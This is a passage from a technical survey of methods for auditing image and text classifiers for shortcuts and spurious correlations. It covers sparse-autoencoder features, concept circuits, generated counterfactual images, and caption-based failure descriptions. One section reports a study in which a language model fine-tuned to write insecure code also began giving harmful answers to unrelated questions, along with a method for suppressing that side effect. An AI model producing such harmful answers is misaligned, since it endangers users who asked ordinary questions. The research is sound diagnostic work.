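Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, applied this to CLIP models, using 30,000 features with at most 64 active per image. They estimated each feature's contribution to an output y, meaning how far y would fall if the feature were absent, by multiplying its activation by the gradient, a_i · ∂y/∂a_i. They flagged a feature when its contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average on genuine images of the class. After inspecting the flagged features by hand, they reported over 220 failure cases on ImageNet classes. Some involved visual shortcuts, while others came from ambiguous words such as "crane",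 which can mean a bird or a machine.

Dreyer and colleagues also examined a classifier that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions using embeddings from a CLIP model specialised for skin images. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink colouring in the background, and accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, which shows that the classifier was using red as evidence against melanoma. If more than about 58% of the lesions in a test set were not melanomas, these changes would raise overall accuracy even though the classifier missed more melanomas.

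Deciding whether red is spurious still requires medical knowledge. Dreyer and colleagues note that redness in the lesion itself can be a valid sign of melanoma.

A classifier can rely on a cue even when no single feature matters much, so switching off one feature may not be a good test of whether it uses the cue. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) switched off eight features of an aircraft classifier one at a time, and the probability of the correct class fell by less than 0.001 on average. The features did mark image regions that mattered to the prediction, but the classifier's evidence was spread over many features and locations. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the colour of the images instead.

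*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. It gives the example of training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that responds to "doctor" then looks identical to one that responds to "male", and you need data that includes female doctors or men who aren't doctors to tell them apart. Similarly, if every collapsed lung in a dataset has a drain, an auditor can't tell a drain feature from a collapsed-lung feature by looking at the images that activate it.

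### Concept circuits

All these methods examine one layer, usually near the output. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in vision models are spread across layers. Earlier layers mostly contributed to encoding the spurious feature, while later layers lost the genuine features. Inspecting only the final layer may therefore reveal the drain without revealing where the network stopped representing the lung.

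Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trace connections across layers. They study vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them in a series of layers. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing the activations it receives, it learns to reproduce the output that part of each layer computes from them. Each feature in the transcoder detects a pattern in one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The strength of the connection from feature s to a later feature t is

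w(s→t) = ⟨Σ_l d_{s,l}, e_t⟩,

where d_{s,l} is what s writes to layer l, e_t is the pattern that activates t, and the sum covers the layers between them. These weights are the same for every image, so the map of connections, or "concept circuit", describes the model as a whole.

Many large weights matter little because they connect features that are almost never active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the proportion of images in which both features are active. A weight of 10 between features that are active together in 1% of images becomes 0.1, while a weight of 1 between features that are active together in 50% of images becomes 0.5. To test this measure, they disabled the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they chose the concepts by raw weight, and did not fall at all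 when they chose them at random.

To find shortcuts, the method first identifies the concept with the most influence on a class score. It then uses images of the class from three datasets to count how often each concept in earlier layers is active along with that one. It flags concepts with a high weight but low co-activation as possible shortcuts, because a hummingbird's own features should appear in most pictures of hummingbirds, while a feeder appears in only some.

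Chen and colleagues show results for two classes. The method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. This is encouraging, but two known examples don't show how often the flagged concepts are real shortcuts.

The rule can also fail in predictable ways. In the chest-drain example, most collapsed lungs come with a drain, so the drain would have both high weight and high co-activation, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the sign of a "causal" concept. Combining several datasets helps only if the cue is less common in some of them. The rule could also mistakenly flag a genuine but rarely visible part of an object as spurious. A high raw weight with low co-activation can indicate either a shortcut or the meaningless connections that the reweighting is meant to suppress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that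 the circuits do not fully capture causal relations and that a person still has to interpret the concepts.

### What a weight change can reveal

If a developer adapts an existing model to a new task, an auditor can compare its weights before and after. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, prove that under certain assumptions the largest part of this change reveals a spurious direction, without any labels. Their main example is a language model that learns to write insecure code and then also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They suggest that the training examples carry both the task of writing insecure code and the persona of a malicious author.

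Each training example pushes a weight matrix in some direction, and the total change ΔW is roughly the sum of these pushes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split each push into a spurious part and a task part, and assume the following:

- **Coherence.** The spurious part has the same direction, u_S v_Sᵀ, in every example, and only its size varies, with average ᾱ.
- **Complexity.** The average task part, μ_T, is spread fairly evenly over r_T different directions, because the task has many subtopics. Individual examples vary around this average by a limited amount, τ.
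- **Surprise.** ᾱ is much larger than both the size of μ_T and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The original model did not expect the persona to accompany the task, so learning the association requires a large change.

Let u_1 and v_1 be the top singular vectors of ΔW, which describe its strongest single direction. The theorem states that

|u_1ᵀu_S| · |v_1ᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ / (ᾱ√N)).

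A value of 1 means the strongest direction is exactly the spurious one. If the task part is half the size of the spurious part and covers 25 directions, the middle term is 2 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.2, so with enough data the match is at least about 0.8. If the task part is three times the size of the spurious part, the middle term is 1.2 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. More data does not help in this case, because it shrinks only the last term.

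Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this a strength, since the theorem does not cover correlations already reflected in the original model. But the calculation returns a strongest direction for any matrix, even when the theorem's assumptions fail, and that direction may be the task itself. They recommend checking for a large gap between the first and second singular values. The first averaged 2.3 times the second in one of their experiments and 2.8 times in another. A large gap shows that one direction dominates, but a simple task could also produce such a gap.

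Stronger evidence comes from retraining the model while blocking changes along the suspected direction. In a model trained on insecure code, this reduced harmful answers to general questions from 59.1% to zero, while the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of tests, down from 93.9%. In a model trained on bad medical advice, harmful answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5%. A model trained on mostly right-leaning financial posts had shifted to the right on other political topics, and blocking the direction removed just over half of that shift. The researchers knew the side effect in all three cases and chose datasets for which the assumptions were plausible, so the method has not yet revealed an unsuspected side effect.

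The theorem is consistent with Lin and colleagues' result that labelled data alone cannot identify the spurious feature, because it also uses what the original model had already learned and assumes that the spurious association is the more surprising one.

### How many features were missed

The tests on photographs and altered images can confirm that a reported feature matters, but they can't show how many features a search missed. The closest available evidence is a comparison of two searches of ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues found that Singla and Feizi had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car".

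That figure doesn't measure what neural PCA missed, because all 100 classes were ones in which it had found something. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the earlier survey found 630 features in 357 classes, evidently in a larger version than the one in the 2021 paper. Since neural PCA found features in only 233 classes, the survey must have found features in at least 124 classes where neural PCA found none. Some of those features may be harmless, as the survey used looser criteria, but others may be ones that neural PCA missed.

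Both searches also stopped early. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons than among the higher-ranked ones, and suggest that a thorough analysis may need more than five neurons per class. They warn that their method may miss cues that heatmaps cannot show, such as gender. The 322 features from neural PCA are therefore only some of the shortcuts in ImageNet models, and nobody knows what share they make up.

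## Evidence from altered and generated images

Jain and colleagues could not tell whether their effusion detector made more errors on AP X-rays because of the view itself or because the patients who need that view tend to be sicker. Comparing more patients won't separate these explanations. A stronger test is to change only the view in a single X-ray. The patient is the same in both images, so the edit caused any change in the prediction. This test also works when the model makes no mistakes, as in the chest-drain example.

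Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the horse tag this way, but they had already found the tag and could remove it with ordinary photo editing. Changing the view of an X-ray or the breed of a dog is much harder. Image-generating networks can make such edits, and some methods also use these networks to search for edits that nobody had thought to try.

### The search for a counterfactual image

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search for a counterfactual image as

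minimise d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M,

where x is the original image, x̃ the edited one and d the size of the change. The target model's score f is positive for the original class, so f(x̃) < 0 means that the prediction has flipped. M is the set of realistic images.

Without the last condition, the search finds noise. Suppose a classifier scores an X-ray by multiplying each of its 65,536 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results, and the score is 5. Shifting every pixel by 0.0076 in the unfavourable direction lowers the score to about zero. Nobody would notice the shift, which is about two of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen. The altered image's distance from the original is 0.0076 × √65,536, or about 1.95. Painting out a drain could also flip the prediction, but if that changes 2,000 pixels by 0.5 each, the distance is about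 22. The search therefore returns the image with invisible noise (an "adversarial example"), even if the classifier relies on the drain.

### StylEx

One way to avoid noise is to consider only images that a generator can produce. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which builds on StyleGAN2, a generator trained together with a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. Each StyleGAN2 image depends on a long list of "style coordinates", and many of these control a single visible property. StylEx works as follows:

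1. Train an encoder and the generator together, so that they can take in a real image and rebuild it.
2. During this training, penalise any difference between the target model's output on the rebuilt image and its output on the original. Otherwise the generator may leave out details that the target model uses.
3. Shift each coordinate up and down in many images, and record the average change in the target model's score.
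4. Keep the coordinate with the largest effect, set aside the images it is enough to explain, and repeat.

The penalty in step 2 made little difference for faces but a large one for retinal photographs. With it, changing up to ten coordinates flipped the target model's prediction on every retinal image tested. Without the classifier-specific training, no predictions flipped, because the generator produced only healthy retinas. StylEx did worst on a classifier of cats and dogs, where changing ten coordinates flipped the prediction on only 25% of images and changing 40 flipped it on 94%.

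In a user study of StylEx, participants watched animations of a single coordinate changing and described the change in one to four words. For the top coordinate of a perceived-age classifier, every participant used the word "glasses", although StylEx had found the coordinate without glasses being specified in advance.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. To make a counterfactual image, a program adds some noise to the original, denoises it, and computes the gradient of the target model's score back through the denoising steps. The gradient shows how to change the image to lower the score. Computing it through the denoising steps suppresses changes that would look unnatural. The program changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats the process. DiME and ACE, two of the methods that Bender and colleagues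 compare, work broadly like this.

Even a realistic edit can be adversarial. A classifier's score has many small local dips, including among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change tends to end in the nearest one. Such a dip may have little to do with the features the classifier generally uses. Bender and colleagues therefore propose three requirements, adapted from a 1993 paper on explaining expert systems, and a method called SCE that tries to meet them:

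- **Fidelity.** The edit should be plausible, and the classifier should respond to it strongly. SCE trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient, which has fewer local dips, but stops only when the original classifier's prediction flips.
- **Sparsity.** Few features should change, which is different from making the total change small. If a portrait is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint change to unrelated pixels may flip the prediction, but a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand. After every step, SCE restores the original pixels in parts of the image.
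- **Diversity.** A classifier may rely on several features, so one image needs several counterfactuals. If the first edit removed a bow tie, SCE prevents the next one from removing it again, so the search has to change something else, such as a hat.

In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) compared SCE with other methods on a synthetic task. The target model was trained to classify the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the training images. An edit counted as successful only if it also flipped the prediction of a second network, trained from scratch to imitate the target model, because noise tailored to one network is unlikely to work on another.

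| Method | Successful edits | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.02 |
| DiME | 6.0% | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | 6.5% | 2.95 |
| DiDAE | 17.5% | 64 |
| SCE | 36.0% | 0.02 |

SCE did best, but almost two thirds of its edits still failed, and each image took about 50 seconds on a data-centre chip.

### Faster edits

DiDAE, Bender and Morik's own method, is faster because it replaces the search with a formula. It takes an image's embedding z from an existing general-purpose network and a list of directions v_k in the embedding space, each ideally standing for one property. It also fits a linear copy of the target model, with weights w. To reverse the copy's score by changing only property k, DiDAE moves the embedding to

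z′ = z − 2 (w·z / w·v_k) v_k,

and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image. For example, if w = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the score is 5. Moving along the first direction gives (−7, 1), and moving along the second gives (3, −4). Both have a score of −5, so a single image yields two counterfactuals, each of which changes one property.

The comparison in the table is somewhat biased towards DiDAE. For the synthetic task, Bender and Morik took its embedding from a network they had trained to predict the square's position and brightness and the background's brightness, so the embedding already encoded the cue. An auditor searching for an unknown cue would not have such a network.

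Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) address this in a later version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, by using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions from a sparse autoencoder. They also limit each move to the range found in real data, since a direction that hardly affects the score would otherwise need an enormous move. They rank directions by how many of the finished images flip the target model's prediction, not just that of its linear copy.

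They tried this on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Two spurious features, railway tracks and graffiti, ranked behind a direction that changed the body of the car. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found the graffiti feature, but the tracks feature, with 40 confirmed flips, was new. The images showed that the automatic label "tracks" was too broad, because the classifier responded specifically to a central view down a receding track. The harm was limited, as accuracy averaged 96.4% across the combinations of class and track view.

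A person still has to decide which edits reveal a shortcut. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) ask that person only whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class, which takes no knowledge of machine learning to answer. If a classifier stops labeling a woman "blond" after an edit that turns her into a man but leaves the hair blond, it was relying on gender. Counterfactuals can also reveal cues that have no location in the image, such as the absence of something.

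### Switching the view of a chest X-ray

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues tested whether such edits can measure a known shortcut. They built ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 X-rays each from a public collection. From one set to the next, they strengthened the link between effusion and the PA view, for which the patient stands facing away from the X-ray source. Illness would produce the opposite link. In the set with the weakest link, 9.9% of AP images and 17.9% of PA images showed effusion. In the set with the strongest link, the figures were 0.6% and 81.0%.

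For each level, Xing and colleagues trained effusion classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. They then used their generator, RadCF, to switch the view of every test image and counted how often the prediction changed. As a control, they mirrored the original images, shifted them slightly and varied their brightness or contrast.

Switching the view changed 11% of predictions at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest, while the rate for the control images stayed flat. AUROC on real images remained between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels. A value of 0.72 suggests a mediocre classifier but does not show that the view is the reason. Xing and colleagues describe the rise in changed predictions as monotonic, but the rank correlation of 0.94 means at least one pair of levels was out of order.

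A second experiment in the same paper, on three of the levels, gives more detail:

| Bias level | Effusion in AP / PA training images | Predictions changed | AUROC, real images | AUROC, view switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% / 17.9% | 7.0% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 3.8% / 39.7% | 25.3% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% / 81.0% | 59.3% | 0.70 | 0.53 |

At the highest level, the classifiers did little better than chance after the view changed. The rates differ from those in the main experiment, and the last rate varied widely across the five folds, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single figure. Effusion was still almost twice as common in PA images at the lowest level, so that level is not a true zero.

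RadCF can switch the view because its training data recorded the view. Like OSCAR, it tests a suspect that someone has already named.

### Generating failures from nothing

An auditor with no suspect can generate new images and see which ones the target model gets wrong. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, did this for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. For the class "fly", the procedure was as follows:

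1. Ask an image generator for many versions of "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record how often the classifier fails. Confusing a fly with a closely related class doesn't count.
2. Collect the failures and group them by predicted class and by similarity.
3. Have a captioning model describe the failures in each group in short sentences, such as "the background is blurred" or "it is on a yellow flower".
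4. Add the description to the original request, generate new images, and measure the failure rate again.
5. Try each sentence separately, then drop adjectives, to find a short description that still causes failures.

Step 4 avoids the selection effect because nobody chose the new images for being misclassified. A generator can also supply as many images as the test requires. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million images to get 20 images of Persian cats that were misclassified as snow leopards.

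| Class and added description | Mistaken for | Rate without description | Rate with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The relative increases are large (497-fold for the fly and 3,721-fold for the crayfish), but the classifier still mislabelled fewer than 1 in 100 flies on flowers as bees. A broader search found higher error rates, with the classifier labelling 7.35% of flying robins as hummingbirds, 17.86% of jeeps parked in snow as snowplows, and 41.67% of fluffy white feather boas as Maltese dogs.

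These failures do not all come from shortcuts. The classifier probably uses the flower as evidence for "bee". But a picture of a crayfish in a net also shows something much like a chainlink fence, so the classifier may have labeled the net instead of the crayfish.

Descriptions in words also let a person test other ideas. Wiles and colleagues put the Persian cat in snow, and the classifier called it a snow leopard 0.016% of the time, five times as often as with a green background. The automatic search had missed this stronger cue. AI agents can also make and test guesses this way, using an image generator as one of their tools.

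### Editing real photographs and building scenes

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from real photographs instead. A captioning model describes a photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (a photo might become a painting). A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match. Filters remove caption edits that would change the correct label, and also remove images that don't fit the new caption.

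LANCE compares each edited image with its original, so it can measure how much a change affects the model even when the prediction stays correct. Grouping similar edits shows which features the model relies on for a class. For "dog sled", ResNet-50 was sensitive to the breed of the dogs, and replacing huskies with schnauzers made it miss the sled. Conventional tests would probably not have revealed this, because few photographs show schnauzers pulling sleds.

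On 15 ImageNet classes known for their reliance on context, the edits lowered accuracy for all four models tested.

| Model | Original | Rebuilt, no edit | Random word changed | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) uses photorealistic simulation instead of a generator. A simulated scene has explicit settings, so a user can change one and keep the others exactly the same, which neither a text prompt nor an edited caption guarantees. However, someone has to build the scene, and the search can cover only what the simulator can represent.

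### When the generator may be at fault

If a generator is asked for a fly and a classifier labels the image a bee, the image may actually show a bee. Photographs of insects on flowers often show bees, so a generator trained on web images could have learned the same association as the classifier. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 generated images from 200 classes and found that 3.95% did not show the requested object and 1.45% did not show even a related one. These images came from simple requests, and the researchers note that more complicated requests cause more mistakes. For instance, a request for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

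The results were similar with a different generator, DALL·E 2. The classifier labeled 9 of 30 flies on flowers as bees, but none of 30 plain flies. The effect is therefore not specific to the first generator, though both generators may have learned the same association from similar training images.

Real photographs are the better test. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 from Google Images for each of four searches. The number of flies misclassified as bees rose from zero to two when the fly was on a flower, and the number of crayfish misclassified as chainlink fences rose from zero to four when the crayfish was in a net. These counts are small, and even if the flower and the net had no effect, both fly errors would fall in the flower group about 25% of the time and all four crayfish errors would fall in the net group about 6% of the time.

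They also tested 36 further descriptions on up to 100 photographs per search, using five ResNet-50 classifiers. For six descriptions, the predicted mistake occurred and was more common with the description than without it. The clearest case was the robin, which the classifiers called a hummingbird in 1.1% of ordinary photographs and 10.3% of photographs showing it in flight. For the other 30 descriptions, the mistake never appeared with or without the description. That isn't strong evidence against them, because a mistake that affects 1% of images has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 photographs.

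Editing can also damage an image in ways unrelated to the intended change. Prabhu and colleagues tested this by having their system rebuild each photograph without an edit, which hardly affected accuracy. The random-word edits are a stricter test because they use the same editing process. They barely affected ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, so the larger drops in accuracy under LANCE probably reflect what the edits changed. For CLIP, random edits caused most of the drop.

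Fifteen people also rated 50 of the edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. The remaining 5% could account for about 4 of the 5.8 points of accuracy that ResNet-50 lost, if it would otherwise have recognised those images at its usual rate. A pattern within one class, such as the sensitivity to dog breeds, is more convincing than the average drop in accuracy if someone has looked at the images that produced it.

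An edit may also change more than one thing. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the diffusion model also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" also changed the people's apparent race. If a prediction flipped after such an edit, it would be unclear which change caused it.

The X-ray experiment has the same weakness. In tests of a basic version of RadCF, a separate classifier's output matched the correct effusion status in only 72.6% of images after the view was switched. The classifier makes mistakes, and the figure was only 80.7% after edits to the patient's sex and 82.7% after edits to age. The lower figure for view may still be partly because switching the view sometimes added or removed signs of effusion.

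The control images in that experiment were mirrored X-rays, which carry no traces of the generator, so they can't rule out that the classifiers responded to such traces. But the same generator edited the images for every level of bias, so traces would not easily explain why the response grew with the bias. Xing and colleagues also trained classifiers on the most biased data with added view-switched images from a separately trained generator. When they audited these classifiers with the original generator, 11.5% of predictions changed, compared with 59.3% for classifiers trained without the added images. The effect of the edits therefore depends on how the classifier was trained.

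None of these checks helps with failures that the generator never produces. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested failed on 8% of real ImageNet flies but only 0.48% of generated ones, probably because the generator tends to produce typical examples. The generator can also misrepresent how common a feature is. About 9% of its crayfish images contained a blue one, though only an estimated 1 in 10,000 real crayfish turn blue. Some failures may also be easy to see but hard to describe. For one crayfish that the classifier labelled a chainlink fence, the captioning model's description included the orange colour and the two antennae but was not detailed enough to recreate the image.

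## Failure descriptions in words, tested on data

Wiles and colleagues had a captioning model describe a classifier's failures, then generated new images to test each description. Several other tools test descriptions on existing data instead. A captioner or language model proposes a phrase, such as "on a flower", and the tool calculates whether the phrase fits the failures better than it fits comparable examples. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) presented an early version of this method for comparing two collections of text, in which the language model GPT-3 proposed descriptions and a second model verified them.

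The verifier checks one example at a time, so a proposed description is useful only if it can be checked on a single example. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) illustrates this with popular definitions from Urban Dictionary, a slang website. GPT-3 might propose that these definitions are "more likely to include slang" than others, which can't be checked on a single definition. The system therefore has GPT-3 rewrite such proposals into a form the verifier can check, such as "includes slang".

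### Keywords from captions of errors

The simplest of these tools for images is Bias-to-Text (B2T), by Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. For each class, a captioning model describes the images that the target model gets wrong, and a standard algorithm extracts the most characteristic words from the captions. B2T then gives each keyword a the score

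s(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct),

where sim is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between the keyword a and a set of images. A word that fits all images of the class equally well scores about zero. Domino also matches words to images through CLIP, but it chooses from a list written in advance, whereas B2T takes its words from the captions.

For a classifier that relies on the background, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 on waterbirds and "bird" scored −0.09 (the published scores are evidently rescaled). The keyword describes the misclassified images, so the shortcut is its opposite. In this case, the classifier expects water behind a waterbird. Similarly, "man" came up for misclassified blond people because the classifier associates blond hair with women.

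B2T also found patterns that Kim and colleagues had not looked for. In household photographs from countries with different incomes, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave", apparently because wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark places. In ImageNet, the keyword for ants mistaken for bees was "flower". For some images labelled "fly", the keyword was "bee" because the images were mislabelled and actually showed bees. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish between a shortcut, an unfamiliar kind of image and a labelling mistake.

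As a check, Kim and colleagues compared each keyword's score with the classifier's accuracy on images similar to that keyword, and found a correlation of −0.95. This provides less support than it appears to, because they computed the accuracy measure by varying a threshold on the same CLIP similarity, so both numbers describe how well the keyword separates errors from correct answers. B2T also scores keywords on the same errors it extracted them from, which can produce the selection effect described earlier. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) accepts slice discovery tools as sources of candidates only if users keep proposals based on the model's results separate from the data that validates them.

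### SPELUNKA: what a model ranks first

SPELUNKA, by Parent and colleagues, examines models that rank images by their relevance to a text query, as an image search does. Such a task may have no right answers, and so no errors to caption. For the query "person" on a set of portraits, no ranking is correct, but a model that puts smiling faces first has an association its users may want to know about. SPELUNKA works as follows:

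1. Caption every image in the set.
2. Have a language model extract objects and descriptors of at most two words, such as "brick wall", from each caption.
3. Merge entries with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television", and drop those that appear fewer than ten times.
4. Rank the images with the target model, and compare how often each entity appears in the captions of the top k images and in the captions of the whole set.
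5. Resample the images 1,000 times (a bootstrap), and report an entity if the 95% interval for its shift excludes zero. The usual minimum shift is 5 percentage points.

The model AIMv2 ranked images from FairFace, a collection of portraits, for the query "person". "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common among the top images than in the whole set, and "smiling" was 12.3 points more common. The intervals apply to each entity separately, so about one in 20 entities with no real shift would pass this test by chance, although the 5-point minimum removes some of them.

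Captioners make mistakes, and Parent and colleagues prove that under one assumption these mistakes do not reverse the direction of a shift. Let α be the probability that the captioner mentions an entity that is in the image (the true positive rate), and β the probability that it mentions one that is not (the false positive rate). If the entity is really in a share p of the images, the expected share of captions that mention it is

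αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p.

Subtracting the value for the whole set from the value for the top images cancels the β at the front, which leaves

observed shift = (α − β) × true shift.

Suppose 50% of the top images and 30% of all images contain a window, so the true shift is 0.20. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.1, windows appear in 40% of the top captions and 28% of all captions. The observed shift is 0.12, or 0.20 × (0.7 − 0.1). This is smaller than the true shift but has the same sign, as it does whenever α is greater than β.

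That result concerns averages. For a finite number of images, the observed shift lies within

ε = √(½ (1/k + 1/n) log(4/δ))

of this value with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the size of the whole set. With 2,000 images, a top 100 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.15. This is more than the expected shift of 0.12, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee the right sign in the window example. It would need about the top 165 images. The bound is conservative, and the captioner will usually do better than this.

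### A captioner that errs unevenly

The proof allows α and β to differ between entities, but assumes that for any one entity they are the same in the top images as in the whole set. Suppose 30% of the top images and 30% of the whole set contain a window, and α is 0.7 in both, but β is 0.25 among the top images and 0.1 overall. Then 38.5% of the top captions and 28% of all captions would mention a window. SPELUNKA would report a shift of more than 10 points, even though windows are equally common in both groups.

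Such a difference is plausible, because the top images are those that look most typical of the query, and captioners may fill in what usually accompanies a typical scene. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) found that models for three-dimensional indoor scenes were more likely to report an absent object if it often occurs alongside others. A captioner trained on data similar to the target model's might even share the association under investigation. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that older captioning models mentioned absent objects significantly more often on one image collection than on another, while newer ones rarely did so on either. Parent and colleagues mainly used BLIP, a captioner from 2022, but two newer captioners gave broadly similar results. Repeating the analysis with a different captioner is a sensible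 check.

Parent and colleagues also tested whether the shifts they found on FairFace would recur in UTKFace, another set of portraits. Of the 15 comparable combinations of entity and model with a significant shift of at least 5 points on FairFace, 14 shifted in the same direction on UTKFace. The exception was "smiling" for one CLIP model, which went from −8.7 points to +2.0. Some of the other shifts were much smaller on UTKFace, such as "shirt", which fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. The agreement is good evidence that the shifts are not quirks of one dataset, but a captioner that made the same uneven errors on both would also produce it.

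In another test, they measured how similar each image was to the 16 entities with the largest shifts, and trained a classifier to predict from these similarities whether the image would be in the top 5% of the ranking. The average AUROC over six queries was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a method adapted from Domino, so the entities describe the ranking well. But they may not be spurious. For example, "bracelet" could help predict the ranking for "jewelry" because bracelets are jewelry.

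The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Parent and colleagues turned a random half of a set of television photographs black and white, then had a CLIP model rank them for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 were black and white, and SPELUNKA identified this as the largest shift. When the researchers removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, the proportion of black-and-white photographs in the top 20 rose to about half.

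### UNMASK: from a pattern in the data to reliance by the model

UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, applies the same idea to text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as "the two sentences share more than two words". For each pattern, it also writes a line of code that returns true or false for any example. A second model checks the code against the description and sends faulty code back for rewriting. The code then determines which examples fit the description, so no captioner is needed.

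The statistical stage uses Fisher's exact test to find expressions associated with a label. It limits the false discovery rate and requires each association to appear again in held-out data. On the MNLI sentence pairs, this stage and the removal of duplicates reduced 625 proposals to ten.

These ten patterns are in the dataset, but a model may not rely on them. To find out whether it does, UNMASK first checks examples that contain a pattern but lack its usual label. A model that relies on the pattern should often predict the usual label anyway. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the edit preserved the meaning relevant to the label. A pattern counts as used if the probability of its associated label falls significantly after the edit.

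| Pattern in the sentence pair | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Change in probability after the edit | Verified in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
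| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, although the average drop of 7.4 points was close to the drop for negation, which passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

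On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, both models relied on all ten selected features. Six of these contained words for religious, ethnic or other identities. Together they covered six of the eight identities that annotators had marked, although UNMASK had no access to those annotations. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points on average. The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which many people would consider a legitimate sign of toxicity.

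When several patterns occurred in one comment, the edits removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern. In a stricter test that removed only one pattern, BERT's reliance on interjections was no longer significant. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

This procedure also helps explain the earlier sentiment result. Words such as "excellent" predicted positive film reviews with odds ratios of about 5, yet removing them had almost no effect. An edit that deletes "excellent" but keeps the review positive has to express the praise some other way, and the model evidently responded to that praise too. UNMASK therefore detects reliance on a pattern beyond the meaning it carries.

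### Tag combinations and relational hypotheses

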